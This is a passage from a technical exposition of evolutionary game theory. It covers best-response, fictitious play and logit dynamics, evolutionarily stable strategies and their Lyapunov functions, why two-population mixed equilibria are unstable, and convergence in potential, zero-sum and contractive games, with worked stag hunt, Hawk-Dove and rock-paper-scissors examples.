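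Some ties allow only one path. In one-population Hawk-Dove, the share that escalates moves towards its equilibrium value *v*/*c*, reaches it in finite time and stays there, because escalating is the better action below *v*/*c* and displaying is better above it. If *v*/*c* is 1/2 and everyone starts by displaying, the population reaches equilibrium after ln 2 units of time. Under the replicator dynamic, the population never leaves that starting state, and from any mixed start other than the equilibrium it approaches 1/2 without reaching it.

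According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, almost every starting state has exactly one path. The exceptions include states that lead to a tie like the one in the stag hunt. Suppose two pools of hunters start with stag shares of 90 and 70 per cent. The first pool moves towards hare and the second towards stag, and both reach 75 per cent at the same moment, after about 0.18 units of time. The path can then stay there or head for either pure equilibrium. If the second pool starts at 60 per cent instead, it is still at about 67 per cent when the first pool falls to 75. Both pools then move towards hare, and the path is unique.

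### Fictitious play on a slower clock

The record in fictitious play also moves towards a best response, but by a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the remaining distance in each round. In continuous time, the record is the running average of past play, x(t) = (1/t)∫a(s)ds, taken from 0 to *t*. Differentiating it gives dx/dt = [a(t) − x(t)]/t. Since the current action a(t) is a best response to the opponent's record, the pair of records follows

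dx/dt ∈ [BR(x) − x]/t.

If we now measure time by its logarithm, s = ln t, then dx/ds = t(dx/dt), and the factor of 1/*t* disappears:

dx/ds ∈ BR(x) − x.

Continuous fictitious play therefore follows the same paths as the best-response dynamic with two populations, but ever more slowly. If both players' records show a stag share of 0.7 at *t* = 1, the share is then 0.7/*t*, so it falls to 1 per cent at *t* = 70 and to 0.01 per cent at *t* = 7,000. The best-response dynamic reaches these shares after about 4.2 and 8.9 units of time. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) describes fictitious play as exponentially slower for this reason. Because the paths are the same, a proof that one process converges, as in zero-sum games, also covers the other. Discrete fictitious play can converge arbitrarily slowly in zero-sum games, according to *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial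 Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026).

The equivalence holds exactly only in continuous time. *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I* (2021) treats discrete fictitious play as an Euler approximation, which follows the best-response dynamic in a series of short straight steps. The steps shrink but can still matter, as they do in Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's game. A player's regret is the extra payoff per round the player would have earned by always using the best single action. The mismatched players' largest regret never falls below 0.586. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that under continuous fictitious play, a player's largest regret shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, whatever the opponent does. In continuous time, an action remains a best response while the player uses it, but in discrete time it may stop being one as soon as the round ends, so the two players can keep overshooting the tie together.

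### Smoothing the best response

Someone who follows an exact best response hunts hare when the stag share is 0.749 and stag when it is 0.751. The logit rule replaces this jump with a gradual change. Players choose strategy *i* with probability

Pᵢ(x) = e^(uᵢ(x)/η)/Σ e^(uⱼ(x)/η),

where η is the noise level. As η approaches zero, the probability of choosing the best strategy approaches 1. As η grows, all the probabilities become more equal. With η = 0.1, hunters choose stag with probability 0.40 when the stag share is 0.74, 0.50 when it is 0.75 and 0.60 when it is 0.76.

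There are two standard ways to derive the formula. In one, players add a random error, drawn from a double exponential distribution, to each strategy's payoff and choose the strategy with the highest total. In the other, they choose probabilities *y* to maximise their expected payoff plus −η Σ yᵢ ln yᵢ, a term that is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread.

The logit dynamic, dx/dt = P(x) − x, is an ordinary differential equation with one path from each state, because players choose tied strategies with equal probability. The mixed equilibrium therefore need not be a rest point. At a stag share of 3/4, only half of the hunters who reconsider choose stag, so the share falls. With η = 0.1, the interior rest point moves up to about 0.78, and a population that starts at 0.77 ends up near all-hare instead of at all-stag. If η exceeds about 0.28, the only rest point is close to all-hare.

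Dominated strategies no longer disappear completely either. If defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating and η is 0.25, about 1.8 per cent of the population still cooperates in the long run.

In stochastic fictitious play, which Fudenberg and Kreps introduced in 1993, players best-respond to the record of past play after random shocks to their payoffs. The logit rule is the special case in which the shocks follow the double exponential distribution. The shocks let players' choice probabilities converge to a mixed strategy, whereas under the exact rule players almost always choose a pure strategy, so only the frequencies of their choices can do so. The logit formula also connects best-response learning with the replicator dynamic, because exponential weights applies the same formula to running totals of payoffs. Players who instead choose the strategy with the highest total follow fictitious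 play.

### What players need to know

| Rule | Information a player uses |
|---|---|
| **Proportional imitation** | Own payoff, and one other person's strategy and payoff |
| **Alternating best response** | The opponent's current action, and own payoff from each reply |
| **Simultaneous best response** | The opponent's last action, and own payoff from each reply |
| **Fictitious play** | The opponent's past frequencies, and own payoff from each reply |
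| **Best-response dynamic** | Which strategy currently earns the most |
| **Logit rule** | The current payoff of every strategy |

None of these rules requires players to know their opponents' payoffs. Under the best-response dynamic, players do not need to know their own payoff function either, if they can see what each strategy currently earns. A commuter with a list of current journey times can choose the fastest route without knowing how traffic produces the delays. But someone has to compile that list, including times for routes that nobody is using. Imitators need only two payoffs and do not have to know what other strategies exist.

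Exact best responses also require precise information when payoffs are close, which Sandholm considers a poor fit for a theory of people who pay limited attention. *Best reply correspondence and dynamics* (2013) defends the best-response dynamic as a model of highly rational and well-informed people, who might not move towards better strategies as gradually as other dynamics assume. That defence is hard to reconcile with the assumption that such people never anticipate one another's changes. Hunters who can work out a best response should also be able to notice, after a few rounds of swapping strategies, that their forecasts are always wrong.

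Imitation is more demanding than fictitious play in one respect, because an imitator has to find out what someone else earned, while a player in fictitious play only has to see what the opponent did. Actions are often easier to observe than a rival's profits or a neighbour's income.

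## Which equilibria are stable, and under what conditions?

Strict equilibria attract every nearby state under both the replicator and the best-response dynamic. Some equilibria that are not strict also do, such as the mixed equilibrium of one-population Hawk-Dove. Maynard Smith and Price's evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) covers both kinds. Its definition uses only payoffs, so we can check it without solving for the dynamic's paths. Mixed equilibria are much less stable when there are two separate populations.

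### The two conditions for an ESS

Let A be the payoff matrix, and let q·Ap be the expected payoff of a player who uses the mixed strategy q against an opponent who uses p. Hofbauer and Sigmund call p an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if it meets two conditions for every other strategy q. The equilibrium condition is q·Ap ≤ p·Ap, which makes p a best response to itself. If the two sides are equal, the stability condition requires q·Aq < p·Aq.

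Suppose a few mutants who use q appear in a population that uses p. They mostly meet residents, so they die out if they do worse than residents in those encounters. If they do equally well, they die out if and only if residents do better than they do in the rare encounters with mutants.

In the stag hunt, all-stag is an ESS because a hare hunter among stag hunters earns 3 instead of 4. If a stag is worth only 3, the two earn the same among stag hunters, so stability depends on how they do against hare hunters. There a stag hunter gets 0 and a hare hunter gets 3, so all-stag is no longer an ESS. An ESS resists mutants only while their share of the population is below a threshold called the invasion barrier. When a stag is worth 4, the barrier is 1/4 for all-stag and 3/4 for all-hare.

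Hawk-Dove shows how a mixture can be an ESS. Call the animals that escalate hawks and those that only display doves. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4, two hawks each expect (2 − 4)/2 = −1, and two doves each expect half the prize:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

If the share of hawks is x, a hawk earns 2 − 3x and a dove earns 1 − x, so they do equally well when x is 1/2. Every strategy then earns 1/2, so we need to check the stability condition. Let p play hawk half the time and q play it with probability x. Then p·Aq − q·Aq = (1 − 2x)²/2, which is positive for every x other than 1/2, so the condition holds.

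Both conditions can be combined into a single inequality:

p·Ax > x·Ax for every state x near p, other than p itself.

Suppose residents use an ESS p and a share ε of the population are mutants using q, so that the average strategy is x = (1 − ε)p + εq. The difference p·Ax − x·Ax is ε times the payoff advantage of residents over mutants, so it is positive exactly when the mutants' share is shrinking. With finitely many pure strategies, the same invasion barrier applies to all mutants, so p·Ax > x·Ax for every other x near p. A population moving straight towards p from nearby is therefore always moving towards a better reply to its current state.

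### Why an ESS attracts nearby states

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that moves in one direction along every path. For the replicator dynamic and an ESS p, such a function is the product of the shares raised to the powers pᵢ:

P(x) = ∏ xᵢ^(pᵢ).

Over the whole simplex, P is largest at x = p. Its logarithm is Σ pᵢ ln xᵢ, and under the replicator dynamic ln xᵢ changes at the rate uᵢ(x) − ū(x). Since the weights pᵢ add to 1,

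d/dt ln P = Σ pᵢ[uᵢ(x) − ū(x)] = p·Ax − x·Ax.

Let p be an ESS of a symmetric game with payoff matrix A, and let P(x) = ∏ xᵢ^(pᵢ), which is largest at x = p. Under the replicator dynamic, ln P changes at the rate p·Ax − x·Ax. The neighbourhood inequality makes this rate positive at every nearby x other than p, so P rises along every path near the ESS. A path that starts where P is close enough to its maximum can't leave the neighbourhood, because P would have to fall. It also can't stop short of p, because P keeps rising everywhere else nearby. An ESS is therefore asymptotically stable. Sandholm uses the equivalent function Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/xᵢ), which falls to zero as the path approaches the ESS.

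In Hawk-Dove, P is √(x(1 − x)), where x is the share of hawks. P rises from 0.3 when 10 per cent are hawks to 0.5 at the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, deviations shrink in proportion to e^(−t/2).

If p is an interior ESS, one that uses every pure strategy, it attracts every interior start. All strategies earn the same against such a p, so p·Ap = x·Ap for every x, and subtracting this equality gives

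p·Ax − x·Ax = −(x − p)·A(x − p).

If we double the distance from p in some direction, the right-hand side quadruples but keeps its sign. An inequality that holds for small deviations in every direction therefore holds for large ones, and P rises along every interior path until the path reaches p. There can be no other equilibrium. At another equilibrium y, switching to p could not increase a player's payoff, but the inequality means that p earns more against y than y does. These conclusions can fail when the ESS is on the boundary, as in the stag hunt, which has two such ESSs.

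### A stable state that is not an ESS

Asymptotic stability does not imply that a state is an ESS. Take a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors, in which the payoffs from winning and losing vary with the pair:

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The only equilibrium has 8/19 of the population playing rock, 5/19 paper and 6/19 scissors, and everyone earns 2/19. Hofbauer and Sigmund report E. C. Zeeman's 1980 theorem that, in games of this cyclic form, the interior equilibrium attracts every interior path exactly when the determinant of the payoff matrix is positive. Here the determinant is the product of the three winning payoffs minus the product of the three losses, or 4 − 2 = 2. The equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic.

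A mutant that plays rock with probability 13/19 and scissors with probability 6/19 earns 2/19 against residents, the same as residents do. Against another mutant it earns about 0.216, while a resident facing a mutant earns about 0.147. The stability condition therefore fails, and the residents' mixture is not an ESS.

The two results are compatible because the replicator equation tracks only players of pure strategies, and this mutant mixes. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a theorem by Ross Cressman that a strategy is an ESS exactly when the population's average strategy returns to it from nearby, whatever types are present. These types can include players who mix, but it must be possible to combine them to produce the strategy. Stability against pure strategies alone is a weaker requirement. The stronger requirement matters if individuals in the population being modelled randomise.

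In one-population partnership games, where both players always receive the same payoff, a state is an ESS if and only if it is asymptotically stable. Both conditions are equivalent to the state being a strict local maximum of the average payoff.

### Stability under best response

Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, proved that an ESS is also asymptotically stable under the best-response dynamic, and globally so if it is interior. The product P no longer serves as the Lyapunov function, because the dynamic ignores the sizes of payoff differences. A suitable quantity is the gap G between the highest payoff and the average payoff, which is zero only at an equilibrium. While the state x moves towards a best response b, differentiating the gap gives

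dG/dt = (b − x)·A(b − x) − G.

When there is an interior ESS, the first term is negative and the gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). The gap also reaches zero in finite time. Away from the ESS, some strategy is not a best response, so b lies on the boundary of the simplex. Near the ESS, the distance from x to b therefore stays above some positive minimum, which keeps the first term below some negative number. The gap then shrinks at no less than a fixed rate until it reaches zero, as in Hawk-Dove, where the population reaches the mixture in finite time.

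For an ESS on the boundary, the proof must also account for unused strategies. Sandholm proved in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* that every regular ESS is asymptotically stable under the best-response dynamic and several others. An ESS is regular if unused strategies earn strictly less than those in use and the neighbourhood inequality still holds under a linear approximation among the strategies in use. The lower payoffs to unused strategies push the state towards the face of the simplex that contains the ESS, and the inequality ensures that the state moves along that face to the ESS. Sandholm's Lyapunov functions combine the two effects by adding a penalty for players who use strategies outside the ESS.

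In 1995 Hofbauer found a condition that also covers some interior equilibria that are not ESSs. List all the rest points b of the replicator dynamic on the boundary of the simplex, including every pure state. Hofbauer's condition is that some strategy p satisfies

p·Ab > b·Ab for every b on the list.

If so, there is exactly one interior equilibrium, and every best-response path reaches it within a bounded time. Hofbauer and Sigmund give an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. Suppose the population at the interior equilibrium split into separate groups, each at one of the boundary rest points and playing only among themselves. The condition is that every such split would lower the population's average payoff.

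The lopsided game meets this condition. Its boundary rest points are the three pure states, where everyone earns 0. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 5/19, 8/19 and 6/19 earns 2/19 against each of them. The same mixture helps bound the time the best-response dynamic takes to reach equilibrium. While rock is the best response, the state moves straight towards all-rock, where rock would earn 0, so rock's payoff falls at a rate equal to its current value. The same holds for paper and scissors, so the highest payoff shrinks as e^(−t). It can't fall below 2/19, because the mixture earns 2/19 against any state and the best pure strategy does at least as well. The highest payoff starts at 2 or less, so the population reaches equilibrium within ln 19, or about 2.9, units of time. Under the replicator dynamic, small deviations spiral inwards and take 19 units of time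 to shrink by a factor of *e*.

For the replicator dynamic, Hofbauer's condition guarantees only permanence: if every strategy is present at the start, every strategy's share eventually stays above some fixed positive level. The shares may still fluctuate forever. In their 2003 survey, Hofbauer and Sigmund listed as an open question whether, apart from exceptional payoffs, permanence under the replicator dynamic always occurs together with global stability under the best-response dynamic.

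### A test from the curvature of average payoff

The formula −(x − p)·A(x − p) suggests a test that does not require finding the equilibrium first. Let ξ be any change in the population state, so that its entries add to zero. Then ξ·Aξ has the same sign as the curvature of the average payoff x·Ax in the direction of ξ. The average payoff is strictly concave if ξ·Aξ is negative for every non-zero ξ, linear if it is always zero, and strictly convex if it is positive for every non-zero ξ.

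With two strategies, there is only one direction to check, and the sign is the same as that of a₁₁ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ + a₂₂. This expression equals −1 − 2 − 0 + 1 = −2 in Hawk-Dove and 4 − 0 − 3 + 3 = 4 in the stag hunt. Sandholm interprets the negative case as self-defeating externalities. When some players switch strategies, the payoff to the strategy they adopt rises less, or falls more, than the payoff to the one they abandon. In Hawk-Dove, if 10 per cent of the population switches from dove to hawk, a hawk's payoff falls by 0.3 and a dove's by only 0.1.

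Hofbauer and Sigmund bring together the consequences for the different dynamics:

| Average payoff | Replicator dynamic | Best-response dynamic | Logit dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strictly concave** | The only equilibrium is an ESS and attracts every interior start | The equilibrium attracts every start | The only rest point attracts every start |
| **Flat** | The set of equilibria is stable but need not attract other states | The set of equilibria attracts every start | The only rest point attracts every start |
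| **Strictly convex, with an interior equilibrium** | The interior equilibrium repels all other interior states | The interior equilibrium repels nearby states | If noise is low, the rest point near the equilibrium repels nearby states |

For the replicator dynamic, the three rows follow from the function P when the equilibrium is interior. P rises along every path in the concave case and falls in the convex case. In the flat case it stays constant, so a path that starts away from the equilibrium cannot converge to it. Symmetric zero-sum games are flat because the average payoff is always zero. They are the first case where the two main dynamics differ, since best-response paths do converge.

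The test concerns the curvature of the average payoff, which need not be highest at the equilibrium. In Hawk-Dove, the average payoff is 1 − 2x², where x is the share of hawks. This function is strictly concave, but it is highest when there are no hawks.

Many games fall outside all three rows. The lopsided game is convex when players switch between rock and paper and concave when they switch between rock and scissors, so the test is inconclusive, although the equilibrium is stable under both dynamics. The results also do not hold for every sensible adjustment rule. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that, for any matrix game with a single equilibrium, one can construct a dynamic that always moves towards a better reply and converges to that equilibrium from every starting point. Strict convexity therefore makes an equilibrium unstable under the standard dynamics, but another dynamic may still reach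 it.

### Stable sets of equilibria

Sometimes a set of equilibria attracts nearby states although no single equilibrium in it does. Suppose hare hunters in the stag hunt can use the eastern or the western woods, with a payoff of 3 in either. If everyone hunts hare, any division between the woods is an equilibrium. None is an ESS, because a mutant with a different preference between the woods does as well as the residents. But if a few stag hunters appear, they die out and everyone hunts hare again, perhaps with a slightly different division.

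An evolutionarily stable set, or ES set, is a set of equilibria that each meet the stability condition against every strategy outside the set, though the condition need not hold against other members. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that under the replicator dynamic, every state in an ES set is stable and the set itself is asymptotically stable. An ES set that contains an interior state attracts every interior path. Best-response paths that start in an ES set never leave it, but in 2003 it was still an open question whether the set always attracts nearby states.

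### Why two populations differ

In one-population Hawk-Dove, the mixed equilibrium is stable because hawks meet other hawks. If each role has its own population, members of the same population never meet, so nothing directly corrects an excess of hawks in either one.

A change of variables turns this observation into a proof. Let x and y be the hawk shares in the two pools. With a prize of 2 and a cost of 4, the replicator equations are

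dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

In terms of the log odds of each share, u = ln[x/(1 − x)] and v = ln[y/(1 − y)], the equations become du/dt = 1 − 2y and dv/dt = 1 − 2x. The rate of change of u depends only on v, and that of v only on u, so the flow has zero divergence. A patch of starting states may therefore change shape as it moves, but its area in the plane of u and v stays the same. A small patch around an asymptotically stable interior point would have to shrink to that point and lose its area, so no interior point can be asymptotically stable.

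Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, extended this transformation to any number of strategies by using the logarithms of ratios of shares. In the original shares, dividing both hawk-share equations by x(1 − x)y(1 − y) changes the speed of motion but not the paths. The velocity of x then depends only on y, and the velocity of y only on x, so this flow also preserves area.

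The argument does not apply to strict equilibria because they lie at corners, where the log odds are infinite. In log-odds coordinates, a patch of states can keep its area as it moves towards infinity and all the shares in it approach 0 or 1.

This leaves equilibria on the boundary that are not strict. If both populations mix, but only over some of their strategies, the volume argument applies to the smaller game with just those strategies. If only one population mixes, the strategies it uses earn the same payoff against the other population's pure strategy. Every other mixture of them is therefore also a rest point, and the nearby ones do not converge to the original state. The same is true of a pure equilibrium that is not strict, because mixing a player's tied strategies gives a line of rest points. So with two populations, a rest point is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic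 if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a version that replaces strict equilibria with sets of equilibria, where any player who leaves the set by a unilateral change of strategy gets a lower payoff.

Reinhard Selten had found a static counterpart in 1980. If chance assigns the roles of owner and intruder, and every animal has a rule for each role, such as escalating as an owner and displaying as an intruder, then no mixed strategy can be an ESS. For example, suppose residents play hawk half the time in either role, and a mutant always plays hawk as an owner but otherwise behaves like the residents. When two mutants meet, only one is the owner, so only that one behaves differently from a resident. Mutants and residents therefore earn the same against every opponent, and the stability condition fails.

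The result depends on the exact form of the replicator equation. Maynard Smith proposed a variant that divides each pool's growth rates by its average payoff plus a constant. Hofbauer notes that this variant contracts volume and makes interior equilibria of constant-sum games globally asymptotically stable. Other variants preserve volume. For example, *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) proves that a log-linear version of the dynamic preserves area in every two-by-two game and so has no interior attractor.

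### Hawks and doves in separate pools

In one population, the hawk share settles at 1/2 from any starting mix of hawks and doves. With two populations, the corresponding state (1/2, 1/2) is a saddle. If both hawk shares deviate from 1/2 by equal amounts, the deviation shrinks as e^(−t/2) when they move in the same direction and grows as e^(t/2) when they move in opposite directions. The two rates sum to zero, as they must if the flow preserves area.

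Two pools that both start with 20 per cent hawks therefore both approach 50 per cent. But if the first starts with 51 per cent and the second with 49, hawks in the first pool face slightly fewer hawks than doves, so they do slightly better than the doves in their own pool. The reverse is true in the second pool. After about 11 units of time, the first pool is 99 per cent hawks and the second is 99 per cent doves. In general, the pool that starts with more hawks ends up all hawks. The best-response dynamic leads to the same specialisation, and from the same start the first pool reaches 99 per cent hawks after about 3.9 units.

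If the pools are owners and intruders, the convention in which owners fight and intruders retreat is a strict equilibrium, and so is the reverse convention. The payoffs do not favour owners, so any tendency for owners to be the hawks must come from the starting shares or from some advantage that this game leaves out.

Interior equilibria of two-by-two games can also be centres, which are stable but not asymptotically stable because nearby paths circle them in closed loops. Hofbauer's example is Richard Dawkins's battle of the sexes, in which males are faithful or philander and females are coy or fast. The test for distinguishing saddles from centres uses a₁₁ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ + a₂₂, calculated from each player's payoffs with the same rows and columns for both. A single interior equilibrium is a saddle if the two numbers have the same sign and a centre if their signs differ. Hawk-Dove gives −2 for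 both players, so its interior equilibrium is a saddle. *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) notes that every two-by-two game is either a rescaled partnership game or a rescaled zero-sum game, and the sign test distinguishes the two.

### Must a stable mixture come from a zero-sum game?

A game of any size is a rescaled zero-sum game if, after we remove payoffs that do not depend on a player's own choice, one player's payoffs are a fixed negative multiple of the other's. An interior equilibrium (p, q) of such a game is always stable under the two-population replicator dynamic. In the exactly zero-sum case, the sum

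Σ pᵢ ln xᵢ + Σ qⱼ ln yⱼ

never changes, because whatever one pool adds to it the other takes away. The sum is greatest at the equilibrium, so a path that starts nearby has to stay nearby, but it can't get any closer in the end. Rescaling only changes the weight on one of the terms.

Hofbauer and Sigmund call an equilibrium a Nash–Pareto pair if no joint deviation from it benefits both players. An interior equilibrium has this property exactly when the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. In a 1996 paper, Hofbauer identified interior Nash–Pareto pairs as the only interior equilibria known to be stable.

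There is reason to doubt that any isolated interior equilibrium outside the zero-sum class is stable under the two-population replicator dynamic. Near an interior equilibrium, the growth rates of small deviations come in pairs of opposite sign, so if some deviation shrinks exponentially, another grows. The equilibrium can be stable only if all small deviations purely oscillate in the linear approximation, and then its stability depends on the nonlinear terms. Hofbauer calculated these terms for games with three strategies on each side and found that they destabilise the equilibrium for almost all payoffs that produce such oscillation. Some paths spiral in and others spiral out, so slowly that only long simulations show it. The calculation does not rule out exceptions outside the zero-sum class, but Hofbauer and Sigmund conjecture that there are none: any isolated interior equilibrium that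 is stable under this dynamic is a Nash–Pareto pair.

Best-response paths in zero-sum games converge to equilibrium, so a mixed equilibrium of such a game can be asymptotically stable under the best-response dynamic even with two populations. Hofbauer's parallel conjecture for this dynamic, made in 1995, is that an isolated interior equilibrium can be stable only if the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, proved a related result for perturbed best-response dynamics, which include the logit rule. A mixed equilibrium attracts all nearby states under every dynamic of this kind exactly when the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. This does not settle the conjecture, which assumes stability only under the exact best-response dynamic.

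Neither conjecture appears to have a published proof or counterexample. *Piecewise Linear Hamiltonian Flows Associated to Zero-Sum Games* (2010) described the best-response conjecture as open. Olszowiec's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Topics arising from 3x3 bimatrix games*, gives partial results on it and "presumptive evidence" that it might be false. If the conjecture is false, some game with a genuine element of common interest has a mixed equilibrium that two populations of best-responders would stay close to.

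## In which games do the continuous dynamics reach equilibrium from every start?

An asymptotically stable equilibrium attracts nearby states, but a path that starts further away may end at another equilibrium or never settle. To prove that every path reaches equilibrium, we need a quantity that only rises or only falls along every path, or an ordering of the strategies that prevents cycles. Theorists have found one or the other in several classes of games. For the replicator dynamic, "every start" means every interior start, because the dynamic can't introduce a missing strategy.

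### Potential games

In a potential game, a single function of the population state, called the potential, describes everyone's incentives. If a few players switch from strategy *i* to strategy *j*, the potential changes in proportion to uⱼ − uᵢ, the payoff each of them gains. Partnership games, in which two matched players always receive the same payoff, are the simplest case. Their payoff matrix A is symmetric, and Sandholm shows that half the average payoff, f(x) = ½x·Ax, is a potential.

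Along any path, f changes at the rate Σ uᵢ(x)(dxᵢ/dt). Under the replicator dynamic this is

df/dt = Σ xᵢuᵢ(uᵢ − ū) = Σ xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)²,

the variance of payoffs across the population. It is positive unless all the strategies in use earn the same. Under the best-response dynamic, the state moves towards a best response b, so

df/dt = b·Ax − x·Ax.

This is the gap between the highest payoff and the average payoff, which is positive until the population reaches equilibrium. With two pools, each contributes its own variance or gap.

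Because the potential keeps rising, paths cannot cycle. If the rest points are isolated, as they are for almost all payoffs, every path therefore converges to one of them. As before, the limit is an equilibrium from every start under the best-response dynamic and from every interior start under the replicator dynamic.

The limit need not be the best equilibrium. Suppose there are three strategies. Players who choose the same one each earn 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strategy, and players who choose different ones earn nothing. If 70 per cent of the population starts on the worst strategy, 20 per cent on the middle one and 10 per cent on the best, the strategies earn 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 on average. Both dynamics then take everyone to the worst strategy. The average payoff rises throughout, from 0.6 to a local maximum of 1.

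Outside partnership games, the average payoff can fall while the potential rises. In the stag hunt, subtracting 3 from both payoffs against a stag hunter leaves both dynamics unchanged and gives a partnership game that pays 1 when both players hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare. The potential is therefore ½[x² + 3(1 − x)²], where x is the share hunting stag. It is 1/2 at all-stag, the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and 3/2 at all-hare, the risk-dominant one. As a population that starts at x = 0.7 moves towards all-hare, its average payoff in the original game falls from 2.86 to 2.44 before rising to 3.

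A traffic game can have a single equilibrium that is not the best outcome. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes x hours when a share x of drivers uses it. The second road is faster until everyone is on it, so both dynamics lead to an average journey of an hour. An even split would average 45 minutes. Sandholm reports a theorem of Roughgarden and Tardos that total delay in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum if delays rise linearly with traffic. This example reaches that bound.

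### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let A hold the row player's payoffs, and let x and y be the states of the two pools. The quantity that proves convergence is the sum of the two players' possible gains from deviating:

V(x, y) = [maxᵢ(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay] + [x·Ay − minⱼ(Aᵀx)ⱼ] = maxᵢ(Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ(Aᵀx)ⱼ.

Neither bracket can be negative, and both are zero only at an equilibrium. Computer scientists call V the duality gap.

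Suppose the row pool moves towards its best response b and the column pool towards its best response c. Then maxᵢ(Ay)ᵢ equals b·Ay, and since y changes at the rate c − y, this term changes at the rate b·Ac − b·Ay. Likewise minⱼ(Aᵀx)ⱼ equals x·Ac and changes at the rate b·Ac − x·Ac. The term b·Ac cancels when we subtract one rate from the other, which leaves

dV/dt = −(b·Ay − x·Ac) = −V.

V therefore shrinks as e^(−t) from every start. It doesn't jump when a best response changes, because the old and new ones are tied at that moment. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, Brown sketched this argument in his 1951 paper. In continuous fictitious play, which rescales time so that *t* replaces e^t, V shrinks as 1/*t*, a rate that *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) attributes to Harris.

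The replicator dynamic has no such quantity. If the equilibrium is interior, the weighted sum of log shares from the previous section stays constant, so a path that starts away from equilibrium can never approach it. Its time averages do converge, however. Integrate d(ln xᵢ)/dt = (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay from time 0 to *T*, and write x̄ and ȳ for the average states over that period. Since ln xᵢ(T) is never positive,

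(Aȳ)ᵢ − (the row pool's average payoff) ≤ −ln xᵢ(0)/T.

So no strategy could have earned much more, on average, than the row pool did. Adding the matching inequality for the column pool cancels the average payoffs and shows that V(x̄, ȳ) is at most a constant divided by *T*. If both pools start with equal shares of three strategies, the constant is 2 ln 3, or about 2.2. The long-run average frequencies therefore approach equilibrium, though the population may be far from one on any given day.

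In discrete fictitious play, even the long-run frequencies may not settle when a zero-sum game has many equilibria. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies games like this one, where the table shows the row player's payoff:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

In equilibrium, the column player plays Right and the row player chooses Top with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While Top's frequency is strictly inside that range, the column player chooses Right and both rows earn the same. The row with the higher total payoff therefore stays ahead, and the row player keeps choosing it until the frequency leaves the range. The column player then chooses an action against which that row earns less than the other, until the other row's total is higher. Moon proves that, under any tie-breaking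 rule, the frequencies approach the set of equilibria without converging to a point in it. The result requires that the row player's equilibrium strategies all use every action and form a set with positive length (or area, with more actions), and that the row player's starting record lie outside this set. A player who starts with no record meets the last condition.

### Contractive games

Let F(x) be the list of payoffs to the strategies at state x. A game is contractive, or stable, if

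(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all states x and y,

and strictly contractive if equality holds only when x = y. Roughly, strategies that are more common at y than at x earn relatively less there. For randomly matched players, the condition means that the average payoff is concave or flat, as in the curvature test of the previous section. The definition also covers payoffs that are not linear in the shares, such as journey times that rise steeply once a road is full. Congestion games in which delays rise with traffic are contractive. Sandholm notes that a small change in payoffs usually destroys the potential of a game, but that a game with a strictly concave potential remains strictly contractive.

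The Lyapunov functions for an interior ESS also work for contractive games. In any smooth contractive game, the gap between the highest and average payoffs shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t) under the best-response dynamic. Under the replicator dynamic, if the game is strictly contractive and p is its equilibrium, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/xᵢ) falls towards zero from every interior start. If the game is only weakly contractive, this sum may stay constant.

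Rock-paper-scissors, with a gain of *w* for the winner and a loss of *l* for the loser, is strictly contractive if *w* exceeds *l*, weakly contractive if they are equal, and not contractive if *l* is larger. With *w* = 2 and *l* = 1, small deviations from equal shares shrink by a factor of *e* every 6 units of time under the replicator dynamic. With *w* = *l*, the shares circle the equilibrium without converging to it.

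Sandholm links convergence to how hard it is to prove that an equilibrium exists. In potential and contractive games, existence follows from elementary arguments. He finds the assumption that people play an equilibrium least convincing in games where the existence proof needs the full power of a fixed-point theorem.

### Replicator rules with extra weight on recent payoffs

A modified replicator rule can stop the cycling in standard rock-paper-scissors. The ordinary replicator dynamic is exponential weights in continuous time, with each strategy's total past payoff as its score. In *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games*, Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) add a term to the score that filters past payoffs. In their example, a payoff received τ units of time ago has weight 1 + e^(−τ) + e^(−2τ) instead of 1, so a new payoff counts three times as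 much as a very old one. The strategies' shares then change direction before their total payoffs do, which damps the cycle. When *w* = *l* = 1, deviations from equilibrium under the linearised rule shrink by a factor of *e* about every 2.7 units of time.

Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that such rules make any isolated interior equilibrium of a contractive game asymptotically stable if the added term is strictly passive, meaning that when payoffs oscillate at any frequency, the term moves at least partly in step with them. This theorem guarantees convergence only from starts near the equilibrium. Their global theorem covers only strictly contractive games with symmetric payoff matrices, where the ordinary replicator dynamic already converges from every interior start. Neither theorem therefore establishes that the modified rule converges from every interior start in rock-paper-scissors.

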